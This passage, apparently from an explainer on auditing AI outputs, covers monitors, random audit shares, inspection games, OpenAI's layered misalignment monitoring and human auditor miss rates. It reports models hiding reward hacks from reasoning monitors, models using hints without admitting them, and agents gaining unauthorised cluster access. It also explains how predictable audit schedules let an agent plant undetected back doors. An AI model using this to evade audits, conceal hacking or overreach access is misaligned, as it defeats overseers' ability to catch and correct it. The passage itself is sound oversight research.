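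Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Suppose a monitor relies entirely on the reasoning, never catches an unmentioned hack, and has a T(1%) of 30% at the start. If it remained just as good at catching the hacks the model did mention, its T(1%) would fall to about 21% by the end, and a developer who had measured it only at the start would not know it had fallen.

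Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. But this was an existing small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The result also does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

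Training can make cheating more or less visible to a monitor. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues put hints in prompts that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and then rewarded models for giving those answers. After this training, 88% of responses used a hint without admitting it. The figure was 99% when the researchers had first tried to make the models less susceptible to hints. It was 6% when they had first taught the models to acknowledge hints, because the models mentioned a hint's influence 94% of the time. A monitor that looks for such admissions could therefore catch most of the cheating by one model and almost none by another that cheats just as much.

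Google could measure the unmentioned hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A monitor can also examine both, but more evidence does not always help it. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have led the monitor to classify a violation as acceptable, but OpenAI has not explained the difference or published the number of records.

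The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. If two monitors each missed 19% of violations independently, only 3.6% would get past both. If they had the same blind spots, 19% would get past both, and the second monitor would catch nothing new.

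## How much of the audit budget should stay random?

Auditors can combine the two methods by spending most of the budget on the outputs with the highest suspicion scores and the rest on a random sample of the remaining outputs. The *random share*, r, is the fraction of the budget spent on the random sample.

Suppose people can audit 1,000 of 100,000 outputs and keep a fifth of those audits random. They read the 800 highest-scoring outputs, then 200 drawn at random from the other 99,200. A failure reaches them if it scores in the top 0.8%, which has probability T(0.8%). If it scores lower, it still has a chance of 200 in 99,200, or just over 0.2%, in the random draw. For any budget b and random share r,

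chance of audit = T((1 − r)b) + [1 − T((1 − r)b)] × rb / (1 − (1 − r)b).

The last fraction divides the random audits, rb, by the outputs left after the targeted audits, 1 − (1 − r)b.

For the invented monitor B, reducing the targeted audits from 1% of outputs to 0.8% lowers the true-positive rate from 30.4% to 27.5%. The random audits add back about 0.15 percentage points. The loss is small because auditors drop only the least suspicious outputs from their targeted audits. Those outputs, ranked 801st to 1,000th, contain 2.8% of the failures, compared with 10% in the top 100.

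The table shows what other random shares would do. A "hidden" failure here is one that always scores too low for a targeted audit.

| Random share | Chance of auditing a typical single failure | Chance of auditing a single hidden failure | Chance of auditing at least one of 500 hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 29.7% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 10% | 29.1% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 20% | 27.7% | 0.2% | 64% |
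| 50% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 99.3% |

The random share therefore protects against widespread hidden failures but not against an isolated one. Even with 500 hidden failures, spending one fifth of the budget on random audits would miss all of them more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of auditing at least one would require about 1,500 hidden failures.

Hidden failures can also add up over time. Score-targeted auditing alone never reaches the low-scoring bad output that the faulty job produces each day. With 200 random audits a day, auditors have a 52% chance of reading at least one of these outputs within a year, compared with 97% if all 1,000 audits were random.

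### Choosing the share

For a single failure of the typical kind, any random share lowers the chance of catching it, as long as the monitor is informative at the threshold. A random share helps when failures recur and resemble one another. If all the failures receive the same score from monitor B, a random share of one fifth gives a better chance of catching at least one than no random share once there are 20 of them. With 500 such failures, it raises the chance from 30% to 74%.

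The right share depends on how likely the auditors think each situation is. Suppose they expect either one typical failure or 500 hidden ones, and care equally about detecting either. Keeping one fifth of the budget random lowers the chance of detection by 2.7 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 64 in the second. This is worthwhile if they think the chance of widespread hidden failures is above about 4%.

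That calculation leaves out what the auditors learn. When a random audit finds a failure, it is one the monitor scored too low, and the developers can train the next monitor on it. Random audits also let the auditors estimate how common failures are below the threshold.

### The square-root rule

The mixed design gives an output just below the threshold the same chance of audit as the least suspicious one. Auditors could instead let the chance rise smoothly with suspicion. Press's 2009 analysis of security screening found that checking people in proportion to suspicion is no better than checking them at random. It also shows how steeply the chance should rise under its assumptions.

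In the example of the 1,000 scheduled AI jobs, the faulty job has a 50% chance of being among the ten suspicious ones. If auditors pick jobs at random with probability proportional to suspicion, and don't track which ones they have already checked, they need an average of 20 checks to find the fault when it is in one of those ten, but about 1,980 when it is in one of the other 990.

To find the best shares, write pᵢ for the chance that job i is faulty, so that the expected number of checks is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ. Now move a tiny share of the checks, ε, from job j to job i. The term for job i falls by about ε × pᵢ/qᵢ², and the term for job j rises by about ε × pⱼ/qⱼ². No such move helps once pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for every job, which happens when

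qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

The expected number of checks is then (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)². Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* to confirm that no other set of shares gives a lower expected number.

In the example, a suspicious job is 99 times as likely to be faulty as an ordinary one, but under the rule it gets only about ten times as many checks. The ten suspicious jobs together get 9% of the checks, compared with 1% under uniform sampling and 50% under proportional sampling. Finding the fault takes about 110 checks if it is in a suspicious job and 1,090 if it is in an ordinary one, for an average of 600.

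### Why an audit queue escapes the result

Press's result applies when the authority keeps no record of whom it has checked, so it may check the same person repeatedly. As Press acknowledges, an authority that could list everyone and screen each person once, from most to least suspicious, would do better. That may be impractical or unacceptable at an airport, but auditors can do it with AI outputs because they have a complete list with scores and can remove each output once someone has read it.

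Hoogstrate and Klaassen compare 16 versions of the search problem, which differ in whether searchers can choose the order, recognise the target with certainty, avoid repeats and remember earlier checks. When searchers can choose the order and checks never miss, going from most to least suspicious gives the lowest average number of checks and the best chance of success within any given number of checks. With m checks, searchers can cover at most m different items, so their chance of success cannot exceed the sum of the m highest probabilities, and checking in this order reaches that limit.

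The difference is large for the 1,000 jobs:

| How auditors choose jobs | Fault found within 10 checks | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From most to least suspicious, no repeats | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| In proportion to suspicion, no record | 20% | 52% | 70% |
| In proportion to the square root of suspicion, no record | 4.8% | 34% | 80% |
| Uniformly at random, no record | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

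Proportional and uniform sampling both take 1,000 checks on average to find the fault, but proportional sampling is 20 times as likely to find it within ten checks. It also beats the square-root rule at 10 and 100 checks. Its average is poor only because it sometimes takes thousands of checks, which a team with a small budget would never make. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng raised a similar objection in 2012. Meng argued that when the number of checks is capped, the aim should be to minimise the chance that the offender gets through, and the average number of checks hardly matters.

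Auditors can still run into the problem that Press describes if several teams check the same AI jobs or user accounts without sharing records, because they may keep clearing the same suspicious ones. Hoogstrate and Klaassen similarly note that police units looking for a robber's red car would have to coordinate to avoid stopping the same driver twice.

All these results also assume that the probabilities are correct. If a new kind of fault made an ordinary-looking job more likely to be the culprit than its score suggested, auditors who worked down the list with a small budget would never reach it. This risk is the main reason to choose some audits at random, and Press's theorem adds little further support.

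### When one check can miss

If a check recognises a failure only some of the time, clearing an item no longer rules it out. Write sᵢ for the chance that one check of item i would reveal a failure that is there, and mᵢ for the number of checks it has already passed. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that, if each check is independent, the best next item is the one with the highest value of

pᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)^mᵢ × sᵢ.

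Each clean result makes a job less suspicious, but it may still be more suspicious than the rest. Suppose a check of a faulty job finds the fault 70% of the time. After one clean check, one of the ten suspicious jobs is still about 30 times as likely to be faulty as an unchecked ordinary job. The auditors should check all ten suspicious jobs four times each before they turn to the other 990.

Without memory, the best shares become proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so items that are harder to judge get more checks. Press concedes that this seems counterintuitive, but it follows because the search is assumed to continue until it succeeds, and a fault that is hard to recognise takes many looks. The gap between the square-root rule and the best ordered search also narrows as checks become less reliable, because even the ordered search then has to recheck items repeatedly.

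When the budget is limited and there are no repeat audits, the advice on hard-to-judge outputs is the reverse. Auditors should rank outputs by pᵢ × sᵢ, the chance that an audit will reveal a failure. For example, an output with a 2% chance of being a failure, which people would recognise 90% of the time, ranks above one with a 3% chance, which they would recognise half the time, because the products are 1.8% and 1.5%.

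### Inspection games

So far, we have assumed that the audit does not affect the number of failures. But a person deciding whether to misuse an AI system may consider the chance of getting caught. Game theorists study such decisions with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping to a rule. *Inspection Games* (Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, 2002), a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, surveys the field, which began with arms control.

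In a simple version, a violator gains G if nobody notices, loses L if the inspector catches them, and would get nothing by complying. If the inspector checks with probability a and never misses, violating is worth (1 − a)G − aL on average. It pays only if

a < G / (G + L).

If getting caught costs nine times as much as success would bring, a 10% chance of inspection is enough to remove the incentive.

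The inspector has a reason to be unpredictable because neither fixed choice is stable. If the inspector always checks, the other party complies and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector never checks, the other party gains by violating. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. The inspector checks with probability G/(G + L), where G is the other party's gain from an undetected violation and L is its loss from being caught. This leaves the other party indifferent between complying and violating. The other party violates with probability c/H, where c is the cost of a check and H is the harm prevented by catching a violation, so a check's expected benefit equals its cost.

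A heavier penalty then lets the inspector check less often, but it does not reduce violations, whose frequency depends on c and H. If the inspector can instead announce an inspection rate in advance and is sure to keep to it, a rate slightly above G/(G + L) makes compliance the better choice, so violations stop. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this *inspector leadership*.

By this measure, a small random share deters very little. If an attacker is certain that one harmful output will score below monitor B's threshold, that output has a 0.2% chance of being audited, so the loss from getting caught would have to be about 495 times the gain to deter the attack. Under uniform sampling at a 1% budget, the loss would have to be 99 times the gain. If the attacker could not influence the score, the chance of an audit would be 27.7%, and a loss of 2.6 times the gain would be enough.

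Auditors can deter more violations with the same budget by checking more often where a violation would be more tempting. Suppose an attacker loses 99 units if caught. An undetected attack gains 10 units if it goes through the 1% of code changes that affect the login system, and 1 unit if it goes through any other change. To deter attacks, auditors would need to check about 9% of login changes and 1% of the rest, which is just under 1.1% of all changes. With uniform sampling, they would need to check about 9% of all changes.

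These models apply best to people and companies that have something to lose, such as an account or a licence. Deterrence does not prevent accidental failures. It would reduce an AI's failures only if the AI expected the audit and changed its behaviour to avoid the consequences. Such an AI might also try to work out which outputs the auditors would not read.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI's system for monitoring its most capable models includes a random draw. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of traffic, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

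OpenAI has tuned its activation probes, which it calls layer 0, to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. Everything they flag goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company adds the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

An AI model, not a person, examines the random 5%. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert someone.

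According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. They don't need a random draw at this stage because the reviewer already covers them.

OpenAI can use a far higher random sampling rate than human auditors could, because a machine reads the samples. Each failure that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching layer 1, compared with 0.2% in the human example. With 59 such failures, there is a 95% chance that at least one reaches it. The reviewer must then recognise the failure. If it recognised half of them, independently of one another, it would take 119 failures to give a 95% chance of at least one flag, and the later layers could still dismiss the case.

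OpenAI's 5% is also a different quantity from r, because it is a share of unflagged traffic, while r is a share of the reviewer's workload. If the probes flagged 2% of all traffic, the random sample would add another 4.9%, so r would be 71%. If they flagged 20%, the sample would add 4% and r would be 17%. A human audit team therefore can't use OpenAI's 5% to decide how much of its budget to keep random.

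Human attention is still scarce. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running urgent alerts around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can reach someone at any hour. Alerts for internal Codex traffic are off, and those for other traffic run only during working hours. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many extra failures reviewing the random 5% has uncovered.

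### Making the draw unpredictable and checkable

Random audits protect against hidden failures only if nobody who might hide them can predict which outputs will be drawn. If auditors read every 500th output, an agent that knew the pattern could put a back door in the 501st with no chance of audit. A randomly generated list gives no more protection if the agent can read it in advance. Diario TI reports that in July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A list of the next day's audits, or the random seed that generates it, would not have been safe there. Auditors should make the draw after the outputs are final and keep the records where the agents cannot change them.

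When a developer draws its own sample, outsiders also cannot tell an honest draw from one picked to look good. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol, NoCherry, that lets anyone check the draw without seeing the rest of the data. Their main example is a private set of test questions for AI models, but they also intend it for code audits and compliance checks.

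The protocol starts with a *hash* of every item, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the item changes. The developer mixes a secret random value into each hash so that outsiders cannot guess the item's contents, then signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers before anyone knows which items the audit will cover. The selection depends on a public *randomness beacon*, a network that publishes a new random number every three seconds and that no single member can control. The number used must come out after the servers have registered the list, and a server must reject a list that arrives too late.

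The beacon's number and the list determine the sample, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The developer then reveals the selected items, and the auditors compare them with the items' hashes. If a selected item is missing, the audit fails. Creating hashes for 100,000 items took a fifth of a second on a laptop, and checking a server's signed receipt took about an eighth of a second, so computing time is not an obstacle at the size of the running example.

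A cheat could still register many versions of the list, for instance by reordering the items, and show only the one whose sample looks best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, a 10% sample and ten bad items. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the cheat secretly makes five draws, the chance that at least one misses all ten is 88%. Widespread problems are much harder to hide. With fifty bad items, five draws raise the chance of missing them all from 0.45% to only 2.2%.

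The auditors prevent repeated draws by agreeing in advance on a name for the audit and on the servers that must register it. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. After the draw, the auditors ask the servers which list they hold, so the developer cannot secretly discard a bad result and draw again. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest, but a developer who can freely create new names or identities can get around it.

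The protocol cannot reveal an output that the developer left off the list. Gaps in monitoring can be accidental and large. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the monitoring that OpenAI used until July 21, 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system did not check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act without handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses. Karamuk and colleagues, like election auditors, rely on a separate check that the list is complete. An AI developer could do this by comparing the list with independent records such as network logs or billing data.

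## What happens when the human auditor misses failures too?

We have assumed that auditors recognise every failure they read, but real auditors overlook some. *Auditor sensitivity*, q, is the chance that a person recognises a failure they read. An audit then catches a single failure with probability q × T(b) under score-targeted auditing and q × b under uniform sampling.

If T(1%) is 30% and q is 40%, score-targeted auditing has a 12% chance of catching a single failure and uniform sampling has a 0.4% chance. Targeting is still 30 times as likely to catch it, because the same q applies to both methods. With ten failures that the monitor and the auditors judge independently, auditor misses reduce the chance of catching at least one from 97% to 72% under targeting, and from 9.6% to 3.9% under uniform sampling.

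In practice, q may differ between the two methods. Whatever raised the monitor's suspicion score may also make a person suspicious, so auditors may recognise high-scoring failures more easily than those in a random sample.

### Better auditors or a better monitor

The table shows the chance of catching a single failure with a 1% budget, using two of the invented monitors from earlier sections.

| Monitor and auditors | Chance now | With a perfect monitor | With perfect auditors |
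|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A (T = 60%), q = 40% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| Monitor B (T = 30%), q = 40% | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Monitor B (T = 30%), q = 80% | 24% | 80% | 30% |

With monitor A, adding ten percentage points to q raises the chance by six points, while adding ten points to T raises it by four. Adding a point to q raises the chance more than adding a point to T whenever T(b) is greater than q. A team with a good monitor and hurried auditors should therefore improve the auditing first, unless improving the monitor is much cheaper.

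One way to raise q is to spend longer on fewer outputs. Suppose auditors with a q of 40% read 500 outputs instead of 1,000 and take twice as long over each. Under uniform sampling, q would have to double to 80% to make up for the lost audits. It would have to reach only 55% with monitor B and 43% with monitor A, because the auditors would be dropping the less suspicious half of the 1,000.

A second auditor can also help. If two people with a q of 40% read the same 500 outputs and miss failures independently, together they recognise 64% of the failures in those outputs. With monitor B, this raises the chance of catching a single failure from 12% to 14%. If they both miss the same failures, that chance drops to 9%. *Errors in visual search* reports that in experiments, people's misses were almost entirely random when targets were clearly visible, but more likely to repeat when targets were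 hard to see. A second reader may therefore catch careless slips more reliably than subtle back doors.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported the original experiment, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). If auditors' miss rate rose by the same amount, a monitor with a T(1%) of 30% would give a 21% chance of catching a single failure instead of 28%.

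People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Each compared a low prevalence of targets, usually between 2% and 5%, with a prevalence of about 50%. At low prevalence, people demanded more evidence, by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

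To see the effect of such a shift, suppose an auditor scores how alarming each output looks. Her scores for benign outputs and for failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, but failures score two standard deviations higher on average. If she reports everything above the midpoint between the two averages, she recognises 84% of failures and wrongly reports 16% of benign outputs. In a pile of 1,000 outputs with three failures, that is about 158 false reports. If she tires of these and raises her threshold by one standard deviation, false reports fall to about 23, but q falls from 84% to 50%.

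Since the auditor's ability hasn't changed, the team can recover the lost sensitivity by asking her to pass anything doubtful to a colleague. This requires extra reading, but it may be worthwhile when a missed failure could do serious damage.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was about 1.0 standard deviation larger (interval 0.1 to 1.9) when people learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people may learn to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication. The average shift may also be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

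All these experiments involve visual search, in which people typically look at a picture for a few seconds. Reviewing code or an agent's transcript takes much longer and depends on reasoning about what the work was supposed to do. Expecting to find nothing wrong could affect performance on both tasks, but the size of the effect in visual search is a poor guide to its size in an AI audit.

### How rare failures are in the audit pile

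Score-targeted auditing makes failures more common among the outputs people read. With ten failures in 100,000 outputs and a T(1%) of 30%, it raises their prevalence thirtyfold, from 0.01% to 0.3%, which is still very rare. Cancer is about as rare in North American breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases per 1,000 women.

Targeting could therefore raise q as well as the chance that a failure reaches an auditor. If auditors recognised 70% of failures at a prevalence of 0.3% but only 50% at 0.01%, targeting would make a failure 42 times as likely to be caught as under uniform sampling, compared with 30 times if q stayed the same. These values of q are guesses, since few experiments have used prevalences below 1%.

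Some data at such low rates come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches and found that detection fell steeply for the rarest items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

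Those figures are for how often each type of item appeared, so a type could be extremely rare even if banned items overall were common. An audit pile may have the same problem. If its failures were spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind would appear in 0.03% of the outputs. However, the players were not professional screeners, and the rare items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

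### People overseeing a coding agent

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to auditing AI work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it and question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail in another third, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the rest. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

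Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking auditors how confident they are would therefore do little to identify the outputs that need another look.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

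People seemed more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, an auditor who has just found a failure may return to their usual level of care after one benign output. With three failures in 1,000 outputs, hundreds of benign outputs would come before the next failure.

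The 39% is only a rough indication of q. It counts only repaired defects, and participants recognised a few that they could not fix. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Professional auditors might do better, especially if their only job were to look for failures. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to expect one than someone auditing real outputs would.

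Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This difference is consistent with the idea that auditors would catch more defects if they had fewer outputs to review and more time for each. It does not prove that slower reading finds more defects, because some of the extra time may have gone into repairs.

### Choosing and motivating auditors

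Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual memory and sustained attention, explained more than half of the variation in their accuracy. Students' accuracy when half the images contained a target predicted their accuracy well when only a tenth did (correlation 0.67). If the same held for code review, a team could compare candidate auditors on a short test with many failures instead of waiting for rare ones to occur.

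Pressuring auditors to miss fewer failures can also make them raise more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had volunteers look for cancers in breast X-rays, 4% of which contained one, and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than those who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and did not get better at telling X-rays with cancer from those without. In a separate experiment, people missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task. An audit team can stress the importance of its own task without deceiving anyone.

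### Should auditors see the suspicion score?

An auditor could use the monitor's score, or better still its reason for the score, to decide where to look in a transcript of several hundred steps. This guidance matters because participants in the coding experiment often ran checks unrelated to the defect.

But the score could also replace the auditor's own judgement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour in 86% of cases. An auditor might skim an output from the random share because its score is low, although the random share is meant to find what the monitor missed. Auditors might also stop taking high scores seriously, since 997 of the 1,000 outputs in the pile are benign. And if the monitor's reason points to one part of the transcript, it may draw the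 auditor's attention away from a failure elsewhere.

These studies did not compare audits with and without scores, so the best policy is uncertain. A sensible compromise is for auditors to record a first verdict without the score, then read the monitor's reason and look again. They should receive random and targeted outputs shuffled together, without being told which are which. Comparing the two verdicts would show whether the monitor's reasons help. The second look takes time, so a team with very long transcripts might show the reason from the start for most targeted outputs and keep the two-step procedure for the random outputs and a sample of the targeted ones.

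### Planting known failures

Auditors cannot measure q from their ordinary results, because nobody knows how many failures they missed. They can measure it if someone secretly adds known failures to the outputs they audit and counts how many they recognise. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for AI companies and cite precedents: American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester knows but they do not.

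If a team adds planted failures directly to the audit pile, the share that auditors recognise estimates q. If it adds them before the monitor scores the outputs, the test covers both the monitor's selection and the auditors' review. Suppose the team adds 200 failures before scoring, 60 score high enough to reach an auditor, and the auditors recognise 24. Then T(b) is about 30%, q is about 40%, and the whole process catches 12% of the planted failures.

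Small tests are as imprecise for auditors as for monitors. If auditors recognise 35 of 50 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from 55% to 82%. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If one in ten of the reviewed transcripts were planted failures, collecting 50 results would take ten weeks. Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of this kind on human reviewers at AI companies, although outside testers have planted failures to measure what automated monitors miss.

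The test also needs benign outputs prepared in the same way, because an auditor who rejects everything would have a perfect q. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test, run mostly on AI checkers, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The test also compared the stated reason for each rejection with the planted defect. One AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defective changes, 44 for the right reason.

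Planted failures can also make auditors more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in four letter-search experiments with students, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, whether in one block or scattered among the others, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the fourth, with 81 students, scattered extra targets raised detection in the ordinary trials from 69% to 74%. The gain did not depend on feedback, which suggests it came from making targets seem more common.

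This fits the finding that feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect worse. People are reminded that targets exist when they get feedback on a planted one, but from feedback on ordinary trials they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. An audit team could therefore tell auditors promptly about each planted failure they miss, without confirming every benign verdict. Adding 50 planted failures to a pile of 1,000 outputs that contains three real failures would raise prevalence from 0.3% to about 5% and give auditors 5% more to read.

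But the benefit may not extend to unfamiliar failures. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Detection improved most for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials, and not at all for a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. Auditors who regularly see planted back doors might likewise get better at finding back doors but not at noticing a sabotaged experiment. The planted set should therefore cover many kinds of failure, and the measured q applies only to those kinds.

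Planted failures must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from their airport that contained projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport had detected 88% of projected threats. If they had caught every unrealistic one because it looked wrong, their detection rate for the realistic ones would have been 82%.

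Another approach is to learn from real failures that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects they find in AI-written work, along with whether people reviewed it and how. A defect found in work that an auditor had approved confirms that the auditor missed a real failure. These records would accumulate slowly, though, and would leave out any failure that nobody discovered.

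## What do the audit results say about how common failures are?

Auditors should look where failures are likely if they want to catch them, but to estimate how common failures are, they need results they can extend to outputs nobody read. According to the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, British auditing standards list "selecting specific items" and audit sampling as separate methods.

Suppose auditors read 1,000 of 100,000 outputs and find seven failures. From these verdicts alone, they can conclude only that the total number of failures is between 7 and 99,007, because any number of the 99,000 unread outputs could be failures. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call such limits identification bounds in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. A confidence interval can be much narrower because it also takes into account how the auditors chose which outputs to read.

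### When the audit finds nothing

If 1,000 uniform random audits find no failures, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of outputs are failures. In general, if n such audits find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The limit is higher if auditors overlook failures, rising to about 750 if they recognise only 40% of the failures they read. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allowed for missed flaws when they planned a search for flaws in AI tests, such as answers left where an agent could find them. They calculated that people who recognise 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts and find no flaws to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. An AI scanner that recognises half of the flaws must read about 120.

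If the auditors instead read the 1,000 most suspicious outputs and find nothing, the limit depends on T(1%). For failures with independent scores, it is:

| T(1%) | Number of failures that a clean audit rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30% (monitor B) | 9 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 3.7% (monitor C) | 80 or more |
| 0 | no number, up to all 99,000 unread outputs |

With a good monitor, a clean targeted audit is much stronger evidence that failures are rare than a clean uniform audit. But auditors need to know T(1%) for failures in live use, and they usually have only an imprecise estimate from test failures. If all the failures get the same score, a clean audit with monitor B puts no limit on how many there could be.

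*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives a similar warning about auditors who use a model to generate test cases. If they find no failures, that result applies to the mix of cases the model generates, which may differ from the mix in real use.

### Weighting each failure by its chance of audit

To estimate the number of failures, auditors need to know each output's chance of audit. Write πᵢ for the chance that they read output i. They count each failure they find as 1/πᵢ failures:

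estimated number of failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the failures found.

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. A failure with a 1% chance of audit adds 100 to the estimate if the auditors read it and nothing if they don't, so on average it adds 1. Every other failure also adds 1 on average, so the estimate is right on average even if the monitor's scores are poor.

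The method doesn't work when some outputs have no chance of audit. If humans audit only the outputs with suspicion scores above a threshold, a failure below it always adds zero to the estimate, and no weight can correct for that. The outputs above the threshold all have a weight of 1, so the estimate is just the number of failures found. PCAOB's rule that every item should have an opportunity to be selected prevents this problem.

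The estimate varies widely when some outputs have a very small chance of being audited. If an output with a 1 in 10,000 chance is audited and turns out to be a failure, it adds 10,000 failures to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but it will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

### An example with seven failures

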